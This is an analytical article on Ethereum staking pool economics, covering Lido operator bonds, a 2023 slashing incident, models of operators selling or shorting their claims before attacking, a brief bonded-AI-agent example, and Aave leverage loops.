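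The DAO's remaining sanction is removal. In 2023 only the operator could exit its validators, because only the operator held the signing keys. Since Pectra, Lido's withdrawal contract can also trigger their exit. Under the parameters proposed in *Future of the Curated Module*, a thread on Lido's governance forum, an operator would have up to four days to carry out a requested exit before Lido forces it and charges a fee. This works well against an operator that neglects its duties but is of little use against an attacker, since signing two conflicting votes takes seconds and a forced exit still has to go through the exit queue.

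The LDO holders who supervise the operators have limited exposure. LDO has a fixed supply of a billion tokens. In late July 2026 LDO's price was $0.38 and the pool held $18.8 billion, according to The Defiant's *Lido Unveils Curated Module v2 in Ethereum Staking Overhaul* (2026). The entire supply was therefore worth about 2% of the deposits it governed. Neuder describes a rule under which a proposal needs a majority of votes, and the votes in favor must exceed 5% of the supply, or about $19 million of LDO at that price. He warned that LDO holders could in theory issue unlimited stETH or replace the withdrawal contract. Lido has since added a waiting period during which stETH holders can veto major changes.

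### The slashing of October 2023

The accident at Launchnodes, one of the curated operators, was a small test of these restraints. According to Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023), Lido contributors alerted the company at 15:55 UTC on 11 October 2023, and it took the affected machines offline within ten minutes, but Ethereum still slashed 20 of its validators.

Launchnodes paid for the slashing losses even though it had posted no bond. *Slashing Incident involving Launchnodes Validators* (2023) records initial slashing penalties of 20.04 ETH, plus 5.66 ETH in downtime penalties and missed rewards. The company sent 25.663 ETH to the pool before that day's balance update, so stETH holders' rewards were not reduced. Further penalties accumulated until the validators became withdrawable on 16 November, bringing the total to 28.463 ETH, and Launchnodes undertook to pay the remaining 2.8 ETH. Lido also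 had a cover fund of about 6,200 stETH, but CryptoPotato's *Lido Finance Slashed For $30,000 On Ethereum After Staking Malfunction* noted that it did not pay out automatically.

Repayment was in the company's interest. If Launchnodes had earned what Neuder considered typical, the whole bill would have equalled about 16 days of fees. It kept its contract, and *What are the advantages of CSM over regular staking?* (2026), written by Lido contributors, lists it as a "Professional Trusted Operator", the default category for established companies. The episode is good evidence that reputation and future fees can make an operator pay for a small accident, but little evidence of what an operator would do if the loss were many times its annual income or if it intended to leave.

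### Lido's curated operators start posting bonds

Lido's contributors proposed a bond for curated operators in November 2025. *Future of the Curated Module* said that relying on reputation had worked well for over five years but gave stakers no guaranteed cover. LDO holders approved the change in July 2026, and Curated Module v2 went live on 27 July. All 34 operators in the old module were expected to move. Twelve had joined the new one by 31 July, according to Lido's *Staking Modules Updates*. The Defiant reported that the old module would stop taking new stake in December 2026 and close around the first quarter of 2027. Much of the stake therefore stays in the unbonded module during the migration.

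The new module uses validators of up to 2,048 ETH. For most types of operator, the proposed bond is:

- 11 ETH for the first validator;
- 0.1 ETH for each of the next 17;
- 0.7 ETH for each one after that.

New operators without a record at Lido would post 11 ETH and then 1 ETH per validator, and could run no more than 80 validators during their trial. No operator was in that category at launch. Lido's *Bond & Key Management* lists the same amounts but labels them test-network values that might change.

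An average curated operator with 250,000 ETH would need about 122 full-size validators and a bond of about 85 ETH, worth $230,000. That is 0.00034 ETH per ETH staked, about 1/220 of the 0.075 that Dordal i Carreras and colleagues recorded for the Community Staking Module. The Block's *Lido begins consolidating $16 billion worth of staked ETH* (2026) reported that Lido acknowledged the bond is smaller than a module open to anyone would need. Lido's reason is that the DAO has already vetted these companies. Lido's contributors say the first 11 ETH should cover slashing "up to medium-severity events".

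The table compares that bond with possible losses. It uses Ethereum's current penalties and assumes that nobody else offends at the same time.

| What Ethereum slashes | Loss | Share an 85 ETH bond covers |
|---|---|---|
| One validator of 2,048 ETH | 4.2 ETH | All |
| 20 such validators | 208 ETH | 41% |
| All 122 of the operator's validators | about 5,300 ETH | 1.6% |

The middle row shows the 2023 accident repeated with full-size validators. Launchnodes lost a little over 1 ETH on each of its 20 validators. Each merged validator holds 64 times as much stake, and the correlation penalty is no longer zero for small groups, so the same mistake would cost about 10 ETH per validator. Lido's holders would again depend on the operator's willingness to cover most of the loss. If they had to absorb the loss in the last row, each would lose about 0.06% of their balance, or roughly nine days of rewards.

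When an operator commits a minor offence, a committee reports it, and Lido immediately locks the amount of the loss plus a fixed fine of 0.05 ETH, or 0.1 ETH for newcomers. The operator can pay this from bond money above the required minimum. If the operator doesn't pay and the DAO doesn't object, Lido burns the locked stETH, which raises the value of everyone else's share. The offences in Lido's *Penalties* include diverting block rewards and poor performance, neither of which Ethereum punishes by slashing.

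The bond is cheap to hold because Lido keeps it in stETH, which continues to earn staking rewards. Holding an 85 ETH bond for a year costs about 1.3 ETH for an operator that could earn 4% elsewhere, and about 42 ETH for one that could earn 100%. The average operator's fees cover either amount if its running costs are not too high. The rewards lower the cost of holding the bond but add little to what operators could forfeit, because operators can withdraw them once the bond exceeds the required minimum.

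A company that could earn 4% elsewhere would already lose 5,900 ETH of future fees by misbehaving, and the bond adds only about 1.4% to that loss. The bond's main benefit is that holders can collect it without asking the operator for the money. An operator that could earn 1,000% elsewhere would value its future fees at 24 ETH. The bond would deter that operator more than the loss of fees, because without the bond it could recover the money within weeks by leaving.

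### Proposals to separate the bond from the rest of the stake

In 2023 several Ethereum researchers proposed building this division of roles into Ethereum's protocol. Under "two-tier" staking, operators would post a bond that Ethereum could slash, and everyone else's deposits would be safe from slashing and free to move.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin begins *Protocol and staking pool changes that could improve decentralization* (2023) by supposing that Ethereum never slashes more than 2 ETH per validator and Rocket Pool lowers its operator deposit to 2 ETH. Holding rETH would then carry no slashing risk, so almost everybody would hold it. If there were 100 million ETH in total, operators would have put up 6.25 million and depositors 93.75 million. Depositors don't control validators, so an attacker who wanted a third of the validators would sign up as an operator and post a third of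 the 6.25 million, or 2.08 million ETH, with the pool supplying the rest of the stake.

He then imagined a network without depositors, where only operators can stake and they stake 6.25 million ETH. An attacker needs the same 2.08 million ETH. With suitably lower rewards, the operators' share of all ETH grows at the same rate as before, because the rewards paid to everyone else in the first network only offset the new ETH that the protocol creates. The first network's 93.75 million ETH of deposits therefore add nothing to its security. Its operators' exposure share is 2/32, or 0.0625, and an attack costs a third of the total stake multiplied by that share.

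Buterin concluded that depositors should do something useful. They could choose among operators, although he doubted that unpaid voters would choose carefully. They could also take on light, occasional duties with no risk of slashing. For example, Ethereum could pick 10,000 small stakers at random for each slot to sign the block they believe is the newest. If they disagreed with the operators, users' software would stop treating blocks as final and display an error, and people would have to resolve the conflict. This would restrain a majority of operators that tried to censor transactions or reverse final blocks, even if those operators had little money at stake.

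Neuder's *Can we find Goldilocks?* develops a design that Dankrad Feist, another Ethereum researcher, proposed in April 2023. An operator could accept up to 19 ETH of deposits for each 1 ETH of slashable bond. Depositors would receive a liquid token and could switch operators immediately. The operator's bond would still go through the entry and exit queues, because it would be the only stake the network relied on for security.

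Each operator would need its own token. With a single shared token, an operator could borrow a large amount of it, redirect the underlying deposits to its own validators, and repay the loan in the same transaction, gaining control of the stake at almost no cost.

The reward rates would be difficult to set. Deposits would earn interest without slashing risk, so people would deposit as much ETH as the rules allowed. If bonds paid far more than deposits, people would post bonds through pools like Lido, and pooled stake would again be exposed to slashing. If the gap were too small, only the largest and lowest-cost operators would survive. In Neuder's middle case, operators' bonds hold a quarter of all ETH.

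The main argument for the design is that depositors would not need to trust an operator with their principal. They could move their deposits without risk or delay to reward operators that resist censorship or punish those that don't. Neuder also argues that Ethereum's security figures are already inflated, because Lido's operators had only their reputation and future earnings at stake.

The drawback is a much smaller slashable stake. With 38.6 million ETH staked at the 1:19 ratio, a third of the slashable bonds would be about 643,000 ETH ($1.7 billion), compared with a nominal 12.9 million ETH ($35 billion) today. Ethereum would still pay about the same total rewards. Most deposits might also gather with one operator if its token became much more useful than the others.

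Another weakness is that Ethereum can verify that a bond exists but not whose money it is. Neuder shows how a pool could collect ETH from its users, post it as the operators' bonds, and share the higher reward with those users. The protocol would record the operators as fully bonded, but the users would bear the slashing and each operator's exposure share would return to zero. If every operator did this, the system would look much like today's Lido.

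Ethereum has adopted neither design. Buterin had suggested that the protocol could first raise the maximum validator balance and later use a threshold such as 2,048 ETH to separate the tiers. The Pectra upgrade raised the maximum, but an operator's bond and its users' deposits still face the same slashing rules. Pools have gone further on their own. *Lido V3 Technical Paper* (Pshenichnyy, Mamin and colleagues, 2025) describes stVaults, a separate Lido product in which a staker chooses an operator and creates stETH against only part of the stake. The rest is held back to cover slashing losses. This buffer protects stETH holders, but it belongs to the staker, who may not be the operator.

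## A model of an operator who sells its claim before attacking

Some pools require operators to post a bond of up to about a third of the stake they run, while others require none. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, who compiled those figures, also modeled the attacks such bonds would deter. In their model, an operator gains control of a large stake through a pool, sells its claim to most of that stake, and then decides whether to attack Ethereum. They call the gap between what the operator controls and what it can lose the "control-exposure wedge".

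### Two dates

At date 1, a strategic operator deposits S ETH in a liquid staking pool. S is the smallest stake that makes an attack succeed. Other operators supply the rest of the pool and never attack, however much they could gain. The pool locks a fraction x of the strategic operator's deposit as a bond and issues tokens for the rest. The operator can sell these tokens to investors. At date 2, the operator either attacks or runs its validators properly and earns rewards.

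An attack has these consequences:

- The operator receives a private gain G, for instance by spending the same coins twice or from trades it placed beforehand.
- Ethereum slashes a fraction γ of the stake S.
- ETH loses a fraction δ of its value because people trust the network less.
- The operator earns no rewards.

The operator's bond absorbs the slashing loss first, as at Rocket Pool, and whoever holds the pool's tokens at the time bears any remaining loss. An operator that has sold all its tokens can lose only its bond, so x is also its exposure share.

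| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| S | Stake needed for the attack | 2/3 of the pool |
| x | Bond per ETH of stake | 0 to 0.75 |
| γ | Share of the attacking stake that Ethereum slashes | 0.45 |
| δ | Fall in ETH's value after an attack | 0.4 |
| λ | Staking reward per period | 0.095 |
| τ | Pool's fee, as a share of the reward | 0.5 |
| G | Operator's gain from attacking | 0.25 of the pool |

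### The largest gain that each arrangement deters

Consider first an operator that stakes S ETH directly, without a pool. If it behaves, it ends with S(1+λ). If it attacks, slashing leaves it with S(1−γ), and the fall in ETH cuts the value of that remainder to S(1−γ)(1−δ). Adding G and comparing the two outcomes shows that the attack does not pay as long as

G ≤ S × (λ + δ + (1−δ)γ).

The three terms are the lost reward, the fall in ETH's value on the whole stake, and the slashing loss at the lower price.

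Now suppose the operator uses a pool, and buyers expect no attack, so each token sells for 1 ETH. If the operator behaves, it keeps the value of its S ETH and earns S(1−τ)λ after the pool's fee. If it sells its tokens and attacks, it has (1−x)S from the sale, plus G, plus whatever is left of the bond. Nothing is left if the bond is smaller than the slashing loss. Otherwise (x−γ)S remains, at the lower price of ETH. The attack does not pay as long as

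G ≤ S × ((1−τ)λ + δx + (1−δ)min(γ, x)).

For a bond smaller than γ, the right-hand side reduces to S × ((1−τ)λ + x). The operator loses its entire bond and one period's reward, and the fall in ETH's price costs it nothing because it has no ETH left in the pool. Once the bond exceeds γ, each further ETH adds only δ to the deterrent, because that ETH loses value but is not slashed.

The table applies both formulas to the illustrative values. The last two columns show the results when the operator could gain 0.25, a value that a later paragraph derives.

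| Arrangement | Largest gain deterred | Chance of attack if G = 0.25 | Token price (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staking | 0.510 | 0 | none |
| Pool, x = 0 | 0.032 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Pool, x = 0.075 | 0.082 | 100% | 0.73 |
| Pool, x = 0.2 | 0.165 | 77% | 0.84 |
| Pool, x = 0.325 | 0.248 | 3% | 0.996 |
| Pool, x = 0.33 | 0.252 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool, x = 0.75 | 0.412 | 0 | 1 |

The bonds of 0.075 and 0.325 match those that Lido's Community Staking Module and Rocket Pool require of a new operator. Deterring a gain of 0.25, less than half of what ordinary staking deters, requires a bond of about a third of the stake. Even a bond of 100% would deter gains only up to 0.478, because the pool's fee reduces the reward that an attacker gives up.

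These numbers are not estimates for Ethereum. The 9.5% reward is more than three times the present rate, the fee is five times Lido's, and nobody has measured how far ETH would fall or what an attacker would gain. The slashing rate also differs, since Ethereum's rules can take an offender's whole stake when validators holding a third or more of all stake commit offences together. With γ at 1, ordinary staking would deter gains up to 0.73, but a 7.5% bond would still deter only 0.08, because the operator can't lose more than its bond.

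Future income also matters, and the formulas count only one period's reward. In an online appendix, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues repeat the game until the first attack, which replaces that reward with the present value of all future rewards. With the illustrative figures, an operator who has no bond and could earn 4% per period elsewhere would be deterred from attacks that gain up to 0.82. If the operator could earn 100% elsewhere, the limit would fall to 0.06. Both limits are too high for Lido, because the operator in this version collects the whole reward after the pool's fee, whereas Lido passes most of it to token holders.

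### What a falling token price restores

Investors who suspect an attack will pay less for the operator's tokens, which lowers the proceeds of selling before an attack. If M is the size of the pool and buyers are certain of an attack, a token is worth

1 − (S/M) × (γ−x)/(1−x).

With a bond of 20% and a gain of 0.25, buyers who were sure that no attack was coming would pay 1 ETH per token, and selling and attacking would be profitable. If they were sure of an attack, they would pay 0.79, and the attack would lose money, so neither belief can be correct. The only consistent outcome is a price of 0.84, at which the operator does equally well either way, and an attack probability of 77%, which makes that price fair. The 77% is easiest to read as how suspicious buyers must be for the market to settle.

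This price response lowers the bond below which the attack is certain from 33% to about 8%. Between 8% and 33%, the attack becomes steadily less likely as the bond grows. The discount cannot rule out the attack in this range, because buyers would have no reason to demand a discount if they knew the attack would not happen.

The discount is also smaller than the full damage. Buyers price the token in ETH, so they allow for slashing inside the pool but not for the 40% fall in ETH's price, which hurts every ETH holder. The pool spreads the slashing loss across all its tokens. With a 7.5% bond, buyers who are certain of an attack pay 27% less for the token when the attacking stake is two thirds of the pool, but only 4% less when it is a tenth. A larger bond deters attacks directly, but it also covers more of the loss and so shrinks the discount, which offsets some of that deterrence.

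The calculation compares an operator that sells and attacks with one that keeps its whole position and behaves. But an operator that has already sold at 0.84 keeps the money whether or not it attacks. At date 2 it compares only the 0.25 gain from attacking with the bond and reward it would forfeit, which total 0.165 with a 20% bond, so it attacks. A discount can therefore discourage an operator from selling in preparation for an attack, but it does not stop an attack by one that sold earlier for some other reason.

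### Why a pool cannot rely on bonds alone

A pool's managers have a selfish reason to prevent attacks. The pool earns a fee on the rewards of the stake it manages, and its total fees rise as more people stake, even though the reward per ETH falls. The risk of an attack drives honest operators away, because their own bonds would lose value along with ETH and their tokens would sell at a discount. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues prove that, for given fees and bonds, the pool never earns more with a risk of attack than without one. This holds even if its managers ignore the harm to everyone outside the pool.

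However, raising the bond does not reliably produce the safe outcome, because it can increase or reduce participation. A larger bond encourages participation by sparing token holders more of the slashing loss. But it also discourages honest operators by exposing more of their money to a fall in the price of ETH, and it weakens the price discount.

Participation determines how much stake an attacker needs. Suppose an attack requires a third of all staked ETH and would earn its organiser 1 million ETH, about $2.7 billion. The bond is 7.5% and the pool keeps 10% of rewards. With 38.6 million ETH staked, the attacker must control 12.9 million and would forfeit about 1.28 million in bond and a year's rewards, so the attack is unprofitable. With 24 million ETH staked, the attacker must control only 8 million and would forfeit about 0.84 million, so the attack is profitable.

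Either situation can sustain itself, since operators stay while attacks look unprofitable and leave when attacks look profitable. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues find that the same bond can support both outcomes, even when it covers the entire slashing loss. Their numerical examples are less convincing than the argument because, by their own formula, the parameters imply safe staking levels of 6.25 and 3.5 times the total ETH supply, which their feasibility condition forbids. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how often the problem would arise at a realistic scale.

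To supplement bonds, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues suggest admitting only approved operators, screening them, capping the stake each one runs, and holding reserves or outside insurance. They consider restricting admission the most direct of these measures because it limits who can gain control of stake.

In *Liquid staking*, Lehar, Parlour and Yuan (2026) model a rush by depositors to leave a pool. They find that a large reserve can make a rush more likely when the pool has difficulty raising outside money, because ETH held in reserve earns no staking reward.

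### Could an operator sell that much?

An attacker with a third of Ethereum's stake and a 7.5% bond would have to sell tokens for about 11.9 million ETH, or $32 billion, which is more than Lido's entire pool. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues assume that investors will buy any quantity at its expected value, but in the model by Lehar and colleagues, more selling lowers the price. With the illustrative figures of a 7.5% bond and a gain of 0.25, the attack becomes unprofitable once the average sale price drops below 0.73. A sale this large might push the price that low even if nobody suspected an attack.

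The seller would also have to convert the ETH it received into something else before the attack, because the formulas assume that the proceeds escape the 40% fall. If it kept the proceeds in ETH, it would be deterred from attacks that gain up to 0.30 even without a bond, which is more than enough to stop the attack in the illustration.

These objections apply to an operator that starts with S ETH of its own. Most operators in existing pools never owned the stake they run. The online appendix has a second version of the model where depositors supply the ETH and the operator posts only a bond of xS, so it has nothing to sell. Controlling 12.9 million ETH with a 7.5% bond would then take about 965,000 ETH, or $2.6 billion. Liquid staking still weakens deterrence in this version whenever the bond is no larger than the slashing rate. With a larger bond, liquid staking can strengthen deterrence,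 partly because this version cancels more of a guilty operator's tokens than the loss the operator caused.

In practice, an attacker is limited by how much stake a pool would assign to one operator. In December 2025, Lido's Community Staking Module, Rocket Pool and StakeWise together held about 1.6 million ETH, less than 5% of all stake. An anonymous attacker could not have reached a third of all stake through these pools, even by running every validator in them. The danger would grow if open pools attracted much more stake without raising their bonds.

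### Operators with a name to lose

Most pooled stake is in pools that choose their operators. Taken literally, the model implies that the unbonded operators at Lido and ether.fi would attack for any gain above one period's reward, but none has. The model's strategic operator has no reputation and no owner who could be taken to court. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues leave reputation and governance to future research.

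*"Hiding" the P + epsilon attack with staking delegation*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, identifies lost commissions and a known identity as restraints, much as Neuder did, but warns that competition could reduce the commissions. If depositors choose operators by yield alone, operators with the lowest commissions attract the most stake, and an honest operator has less to lose as its commission shrinks.

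*Staking Pools on Blockchains* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2022) also finds, using a formal model, that pools lower a blockchain's security while raising honest holders' returns. If pool owners are allowed to divide rewards as they like, malicious owners can attract enough depositors to disrupt the chain.

Lido's depositors do not choose among its curated operators, so a dishonest company cannot win their stake by undercutting its rivals. It would need the DAO's approval.

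ether.fi also divides control itself. It splits each validator's signing key among about seven operators, and five of them must cooperate to sign a message. No single operator can cause a slashing, so an attacker would need to win over or infiltrate five members of every group whose validators it wanted to use. This protection does not depend on how much money the operators have at risk, though it does depend on their being separate parties.

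### Does extra stake make up for smaller bonds?

Liquid tokens make staking less costly, so more people may stake, and an attacker would then need a larger S. In the illustration, ordinary staking deters a gain of 0.765 for each ETH the attacker controls, and a pool with a 7.5% bond deters 0.1225. Total stake would have to grow more than sixfold for the pool to deter the same gain as ordinary staking, which is possible only if ordinary staking alone would have attracted less than a sixth of all ETH. With a 32.5% bond, total stake would have to roughly double. Rewards per ETH fall as stake grows, so the true multiples are slightly higher.

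Carré and Gabriel (2024), in *Liquid Staking*, examine the broader claim that freeing staked capital is beneficial, and their results support it only under certain conditions. They model holders who use their liquid tokens in a lending market. Without frictions, liquid staking improves on ordinary staking. It can worsen concentration when investors are large, and it can reduce security when security depends on people's staking decisions. In another version of the work, they find liquid staking desirable if delegation costs are small enough and the lending platform is well designed. If the platform is poorly designed, security can suffer even when delegation costs nothing.

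Lehar and colleagues study a different safety question, whether a pool survives when many depositors try to withdraw at once. Depositors who can sell their tokens do not need to redeem them, which takes pressure off the pool, although a falling token price can also spread panic. In calculations based on Lido, a moderately deep token market makes a rush to withdraw considerably less likely than under ordinary staking, but this advantage shrinks and can reverse when the market is thin. A deep market weakens deterrence, however, because the same depth that lets worried depositors leave without much loss also lets an operator sell its claim near full value before attacking.

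### Betting against the token

An operator can go further than selling its claim and profit from the damage by shorting the pool's tokens. It borrows and sells them, attacks, and then buys them back for less. Its exposure to the pool's losses is then negative. Tzinas and Zindros (2023) argue that tradable tokens worsen the conflict of interest between depositors and the validators who act for them, and illustrate such an attack. According to *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024), operators who lock no collateral could do this "with nothing to lose".

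G includes the profit from shorting. In the illustration with a 7.5% bond, an attack lowers a token's price from 1 ETH to 0.73 ETH, so a short position equal to about 30% of the pool would earn as much as the bond and reward are worth together. The operator would have to borrow that many tokens, which is implausible for a large pool, but a smaller position could still add to other gains.

Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026), in *Your Loss is My Gain*, consider a subtler attack that does not break Ethereum. Validators contribute to the random draw that picks who proposes the next blocks, and a validator can skew the draw by skipping its turn. In their simulations, an attacker with 20% of all stake used such tactics, sometimes also displacing other validators' blocks, to cut the number of blocks produced by another pool of the same size by about 8.3%. The attacker also shorts the victim's token.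 Over 1,000 days of data on six tokens, pool performance was positively correlated with token returns in the following 180 days (0.39 for Lido and 0.65 for Coinbase). In further simulations, shorting was more likely than not to be profitable against Coinbase, ether.fi and Rocket Pool.

These results assume that traders would mark a token down after an attack as the historical association suggests. Some of that association may be mechanical, because many of these tokens accumulate staking rewards in their price and so rise faster when their pool earns more. The attacker would also need a very large stake. Twenty percent of Ethereum's stake is about 7.7 million ETH, or $21 billion.

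Some services split a token into a claim on the deposit and a separate claim on its future staking rewards. Nadkarni and Viswanath (2026), in *Split the Yield, Share the Risk*, note that validators could also short the rewards claim and then misbehave.

None of these works reports an operator selling or shorting its claim and then attacking Ethereum. Lehar and colleagues found no correlated slashing in the period they studied. The lack of such attacks is weak evidence that present bonds deter them, because open pools have been too small to provide the stake for an attack and the large pools have relied on operators they vetted. It also means that no token market has yet priced an attack in progress, so the model's discount is untested.

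### A pooled bond for an AI agent

The model is simpler for an AI agent that posts a bond in dollar-backed tokens and might cheat a client. The dollar does not fall when one agent cheats, so δ is 0. If detection is certain and the agent forfeits the whole stake, γ is 1. Ignoring rewards, an agent that supplies a fraction x of the stake S is deterred from cheating for gains up to xS.

Suppose an agent needs a stake of $324,000. It supplies 7.5%, and savers supply the rest through a pool that gives them tradable tokens in return. If the agent cheats, it loses $24,300 and the savers lose $299,700. A client who entrusts the agent with $100,000 sees a collateral ratio of 3.24, yet an agent that steals the money makes a net gain of $75,700. Deterring that theft requires the agent to have at least $100,000 of its own in the stake, or 31%. A long lock-up or poor detection would raise that share.

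The deterrent effect of a dollar bond also depends entirely on the forfeiture rule. An Ethereum operator with a large unsold stake loses money when ETH falls, even if the protocol slashes little of the stake. An agent with dollars at stake is not exposed to a fall in price. If the rules took only 5% of the $324,000, the agent would risk at most $16,200, whether it had supplied 5% of the stake or all of it.

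The design of the token affects how well the market can help deter theft. Suppose the agent with a 7.5% bond and a possible theft of $100,000 puts up its stake before selling its tokens, as in the original model. If each token represents this agent's stake alone, a seizure makes the token worthless, so suspicious buyers will demand a steep discount. The model then gives a price of about 0.75 and a 25% chance of theft. If 100 agents with equal stakes share one token, a single seizure lowers its value by only 1%, so buyers have little reason to ask which agents are trustworthy, and theft is certain in the model.

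An agent that nobody can trace lacks the restraints that may hold Lido's operators back, so someone would have to vet it. Who has reason to do so depends on where the seized money goes. If the client receives enough of it to cover the loss, the client has little reason to vet the agent. The savers then have a reason to, because they in effect insure against the loss, with $299,700 at risk.

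## Aave and Kelp DAO: borrowing against staked ETH

An operator can borrow against its staking tokens instead of selling them. A common place to do so is Aave, a set of programs on Ethereum and other blockchains that lend from a shared pool. Lenders deposit ETH or other tokens, earn the interest that borrowers pay, and can normally withdraw at any time. Borrowers must deposit collateral worth more than the loan, but nobody checks their identity.

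### Borrowing once, and borrowing again

Suppose a holder of 10 stETH wants spending money while still earning staking rewards. The holder deposits the tokens on Aave, which counts each one as 1 ETH because Lido owes 1 ETH for it. In its main Ethereum market, Aave (2026) sets a maximum loan-to-value ratio of 93% for collateral that moves with the price of ETH, so the holder can borrow up to 9.3 ETH. The other 0.7 ETH, or 7% of the collateral, is the lenders' cushion.

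If the debt reaches 95% of the collateral's value, anyone may repay some of it and take collateral worth slightly more in return, which is called liquidation. A loan at the 93% limit reaches that point once the collateral has lost about 2.1% of its value in ETH. Swings in the dollar price of ETH make no difference, because they change the value of the debt and the collateral in the same proportion.

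The holder can also stake the 9.3 ETH with Lido, deposit the new stETH, borrow 93% of that, and carry on. Total holdings then approach

10 × (1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …) = 10/(1 − 0.93) = 142.9 stETH.

After five loans, the holder has about 50 stETH, and after twenty, about 112. At the limit, the holder has 14.3 times the starting amount and owes 132.9 ETH. The holder's own share is still 10 ETH, or 7% of the total, so a 7% fall in the value of stETH would wipe it out.

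Whether this loop is worth running depends on interest rates. stETH currently earns about 2.4% a year after Lido's fee. Aave raises its borrowing rate as more of the pool is lent out, gently at first and then steeply. In May 2026, Aave's *Risk Stewards* (2026) projected a borrowing rate of 2.18% for ETH on the Base network, where borrowers had taken 78.6% of the pool, and 10.5% on the Mantle network, where they had taken all of it. The table applies several rates to the loop above.

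| Cost of borrowing ETH | Yearly return after five loans | Yearly return at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.18% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 3% | 0.1% | −5.1% |
| 10.5% | −30% | Liquidation after about 100 days |

The loop beats plain staking only while ETH costs less to borrow than stETH earns. The margin is thin, so a small rise in the borrowing rate turns a gain into a loss.

In *Leverage Staking with Liquid Staking Derivatives (LSDs)*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) found 442 such positions on Ethereum between December 2020 and August 2023, with a combined volume of 537,123 ETH, or $877 million. About 82% of them earned more than plain staking with Lido. Some users staked the borrowed ETH directly, while others used it to buy stETH on an exchange, which was cheaper whenever stETH traded at a discount.

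Loops are fragile when the token's price falls. In May 2022 the Terra system, which issued a token meant to stay worth a dollar, collapsed and crypto prices fell. Holders could not yet withdraw staked ETH, so anyone who wanted to exit stETH had to sell it. Borrowers afraid of liquidation repaid 136,069 ETH of debt, and Xiong and colleagues found that these repayments added to the selling. In their simulations of a steeper fall, forced sales lower the price, which triggers more liquidations and also hurts people who never borrowed.

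According to *Staking Penalties on Ethereum’s Consensus Layer*, Aave now values staking tokens at the rate at which their issuer would redeem them, so a temporary discount on an exchange no longer causes liquidations. Errors in that rate can still cause them. In March 2026 a faulty setting undervalued Lido's token by 2.85%, more than the 2.1% drop that a fully drawn loan can withstand, and about $26 million of liquidations followed (Miller 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*).

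High borrowing costs have also forced borrowers out. In July 2025, lenders withdrew so much ETH from Aave's pool that the interest rate jumped above the staking reward, and many users unwound their loops. Some sold their staking tokens for ETH to repay the loans, while others redeemed them, which lengthened Ethereum's exit queue.

### When the borrower runs the validators

Borrowing against stETH, like selling it, does not weaken deterrence if the borrower controls no validators. This is true whether the borrower spends the 9.3 ETH or stakes it again. Repeatedly staking and borrowing, however, places more ETH with Lido's operators, 143 in the example instead of 10, and shifts most of the risk on the extra ETH to Aave's lenders.

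A loan matters when an operator borrows against the stake it runs. Developers were proposing such loans before liquid staking became common on Ethereum. Chitra and Evans (2020), in *Why Stake When You Can Borrow?*, describe a validator that locks 1,000 tokens and creates 750 synthetic ones against them, much as a homeowner borrows against a house. They argue that this borrowing lowers a network's security, but that it can also keep validators from unstaking when lending elsewhere pays more, because a loan lets them use some of their stake's value while leaving it in place. In their simulations, a fairly sharp line separates safe from unsafe amounts of borrowing, and its position depends on the terms of the loans, the network's rewards and the size of its penalties.

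Their lender is the staking protocol itself, which tracks each validator's debt and can take the stake of a validator that owes more than it has. Aave is a separate program. Ethereum's staking protocol does not track whether a validator's stake backs a loan, and slashes the stake by the usual rules either way.

Suppose an operator stakes S ETH in a vault whose tokens follow the fortunes of its own validators, and a lender accepts those tokens as collateral for a loan of D. If slashing destroys an amount L, the operator loses

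min(L, S − D).

This arrangement works like the first-loss bond at Rocket Pool. With D at 93% of S, the operator bears losses up to 7% of the stake and the lender bears the rest. The penalty for a lone offence is 0.19% of the stake, so the operator bears all of it, as it would without the loan. Ethereum's correlation penalty passes 7% only if validators holding more than about 2.3% of all stake, or 900,000 ETH, offend at around the same time. If the protocol takes the whole stake, the operator's exposure share x is 0.07, slightly less than the 0.075 bond that Lido's Community Staking Module requires for a first validator.

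All of this assumes a non-recourse loan, where the lender can take only the collateral. Aave's programs can seize only what a borrower has deposited with them. A lender could try to sue a staking company with a registered office, but not an operator whose identity is unknown. If a court made the company repay in full, it would again be exposed to the whole loss, up to what it owns.

The next table shows how such a loan affects the owner of a 32 ETH validator over one year. Staking earns 2.7%, the loan costs 2.5%, and the outside return r is in ETH, as before. The last two rows give the present value of what the owner would lose if the protocol took the entire stake on the first day.

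| | r = 4% | r = 100% | r = 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-up cost, no loan | 0.40 ETH | 15.6 ETH | 29.0 ETH |
| Lock-up cost, 93% loan | about 0 | 1.1 ETH | 2.0 ETH |
| Loss from full slashing, no loan | 31.6 ETH | 16.4 ETH | 3.0 ETH |
| Loss from full slashing, 93% loan | 2.3 ETH | 1.2 ETH | 0.2 ETH |

For an owner that could double its money in a year, the loan cuts both the lock-up cost and the possible loss by about 93%. Selling nine tenths of a claim had the same effect. The interest on the loan and the reward on the stake nearly cancel out, so the owner gets back the use of its money almost for free. The lender unknowingly takes on most of the punishment.

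Looping lets an operator control more stake with the same money. An operator that started with 1 million ETH and repeatedly staked the ETH it borrowed in its own validators could in principle control 14.3 million ETH, more than a third of all staked ETH, and lose only its original 1 million ETH if it attacked.

### What stands in the way

The ETH that lenders supply limits such loans. In April 2026 they had supplied about 2.58 million ETH to Aave's main Ethereum market. Even if one operator borrowed all of it at 93%, the loans would support no more than 2.8 million ETH of stake, about 7% of Ethereum's total. Long before that, the interest rate would reach its ceiling, making the position expensive to hold. That would matter little to an operator planning to attack within days, because a week's interest at 10.5% a year is about 0.2% of the loan.

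An operator that borrows against stETH is pledging a share of the whole pool, which would lose less than 0.1% if Ethereum slashed all of that operator's validators. *Staking Penalties* predicts that such a slashing would have a negligible effect on Aave. The operator's loan would survive, but it would not have protected the operator from punishment, because the pledged stETH was hardly at risk.

An operator also cannot pledge a bond that a pool already holds. A Lido operator's stETH bond stays in Lido's contracts, so the operator cannot deposit it on Aave. The operator could borrow the ETH for the bond against other property, but losing the bond would then hurt it as much as losing its own money, because it would still owe the debt, secured by that property. A loan reduces what an operator can lose only when the collateral is the stake that can be slashed.

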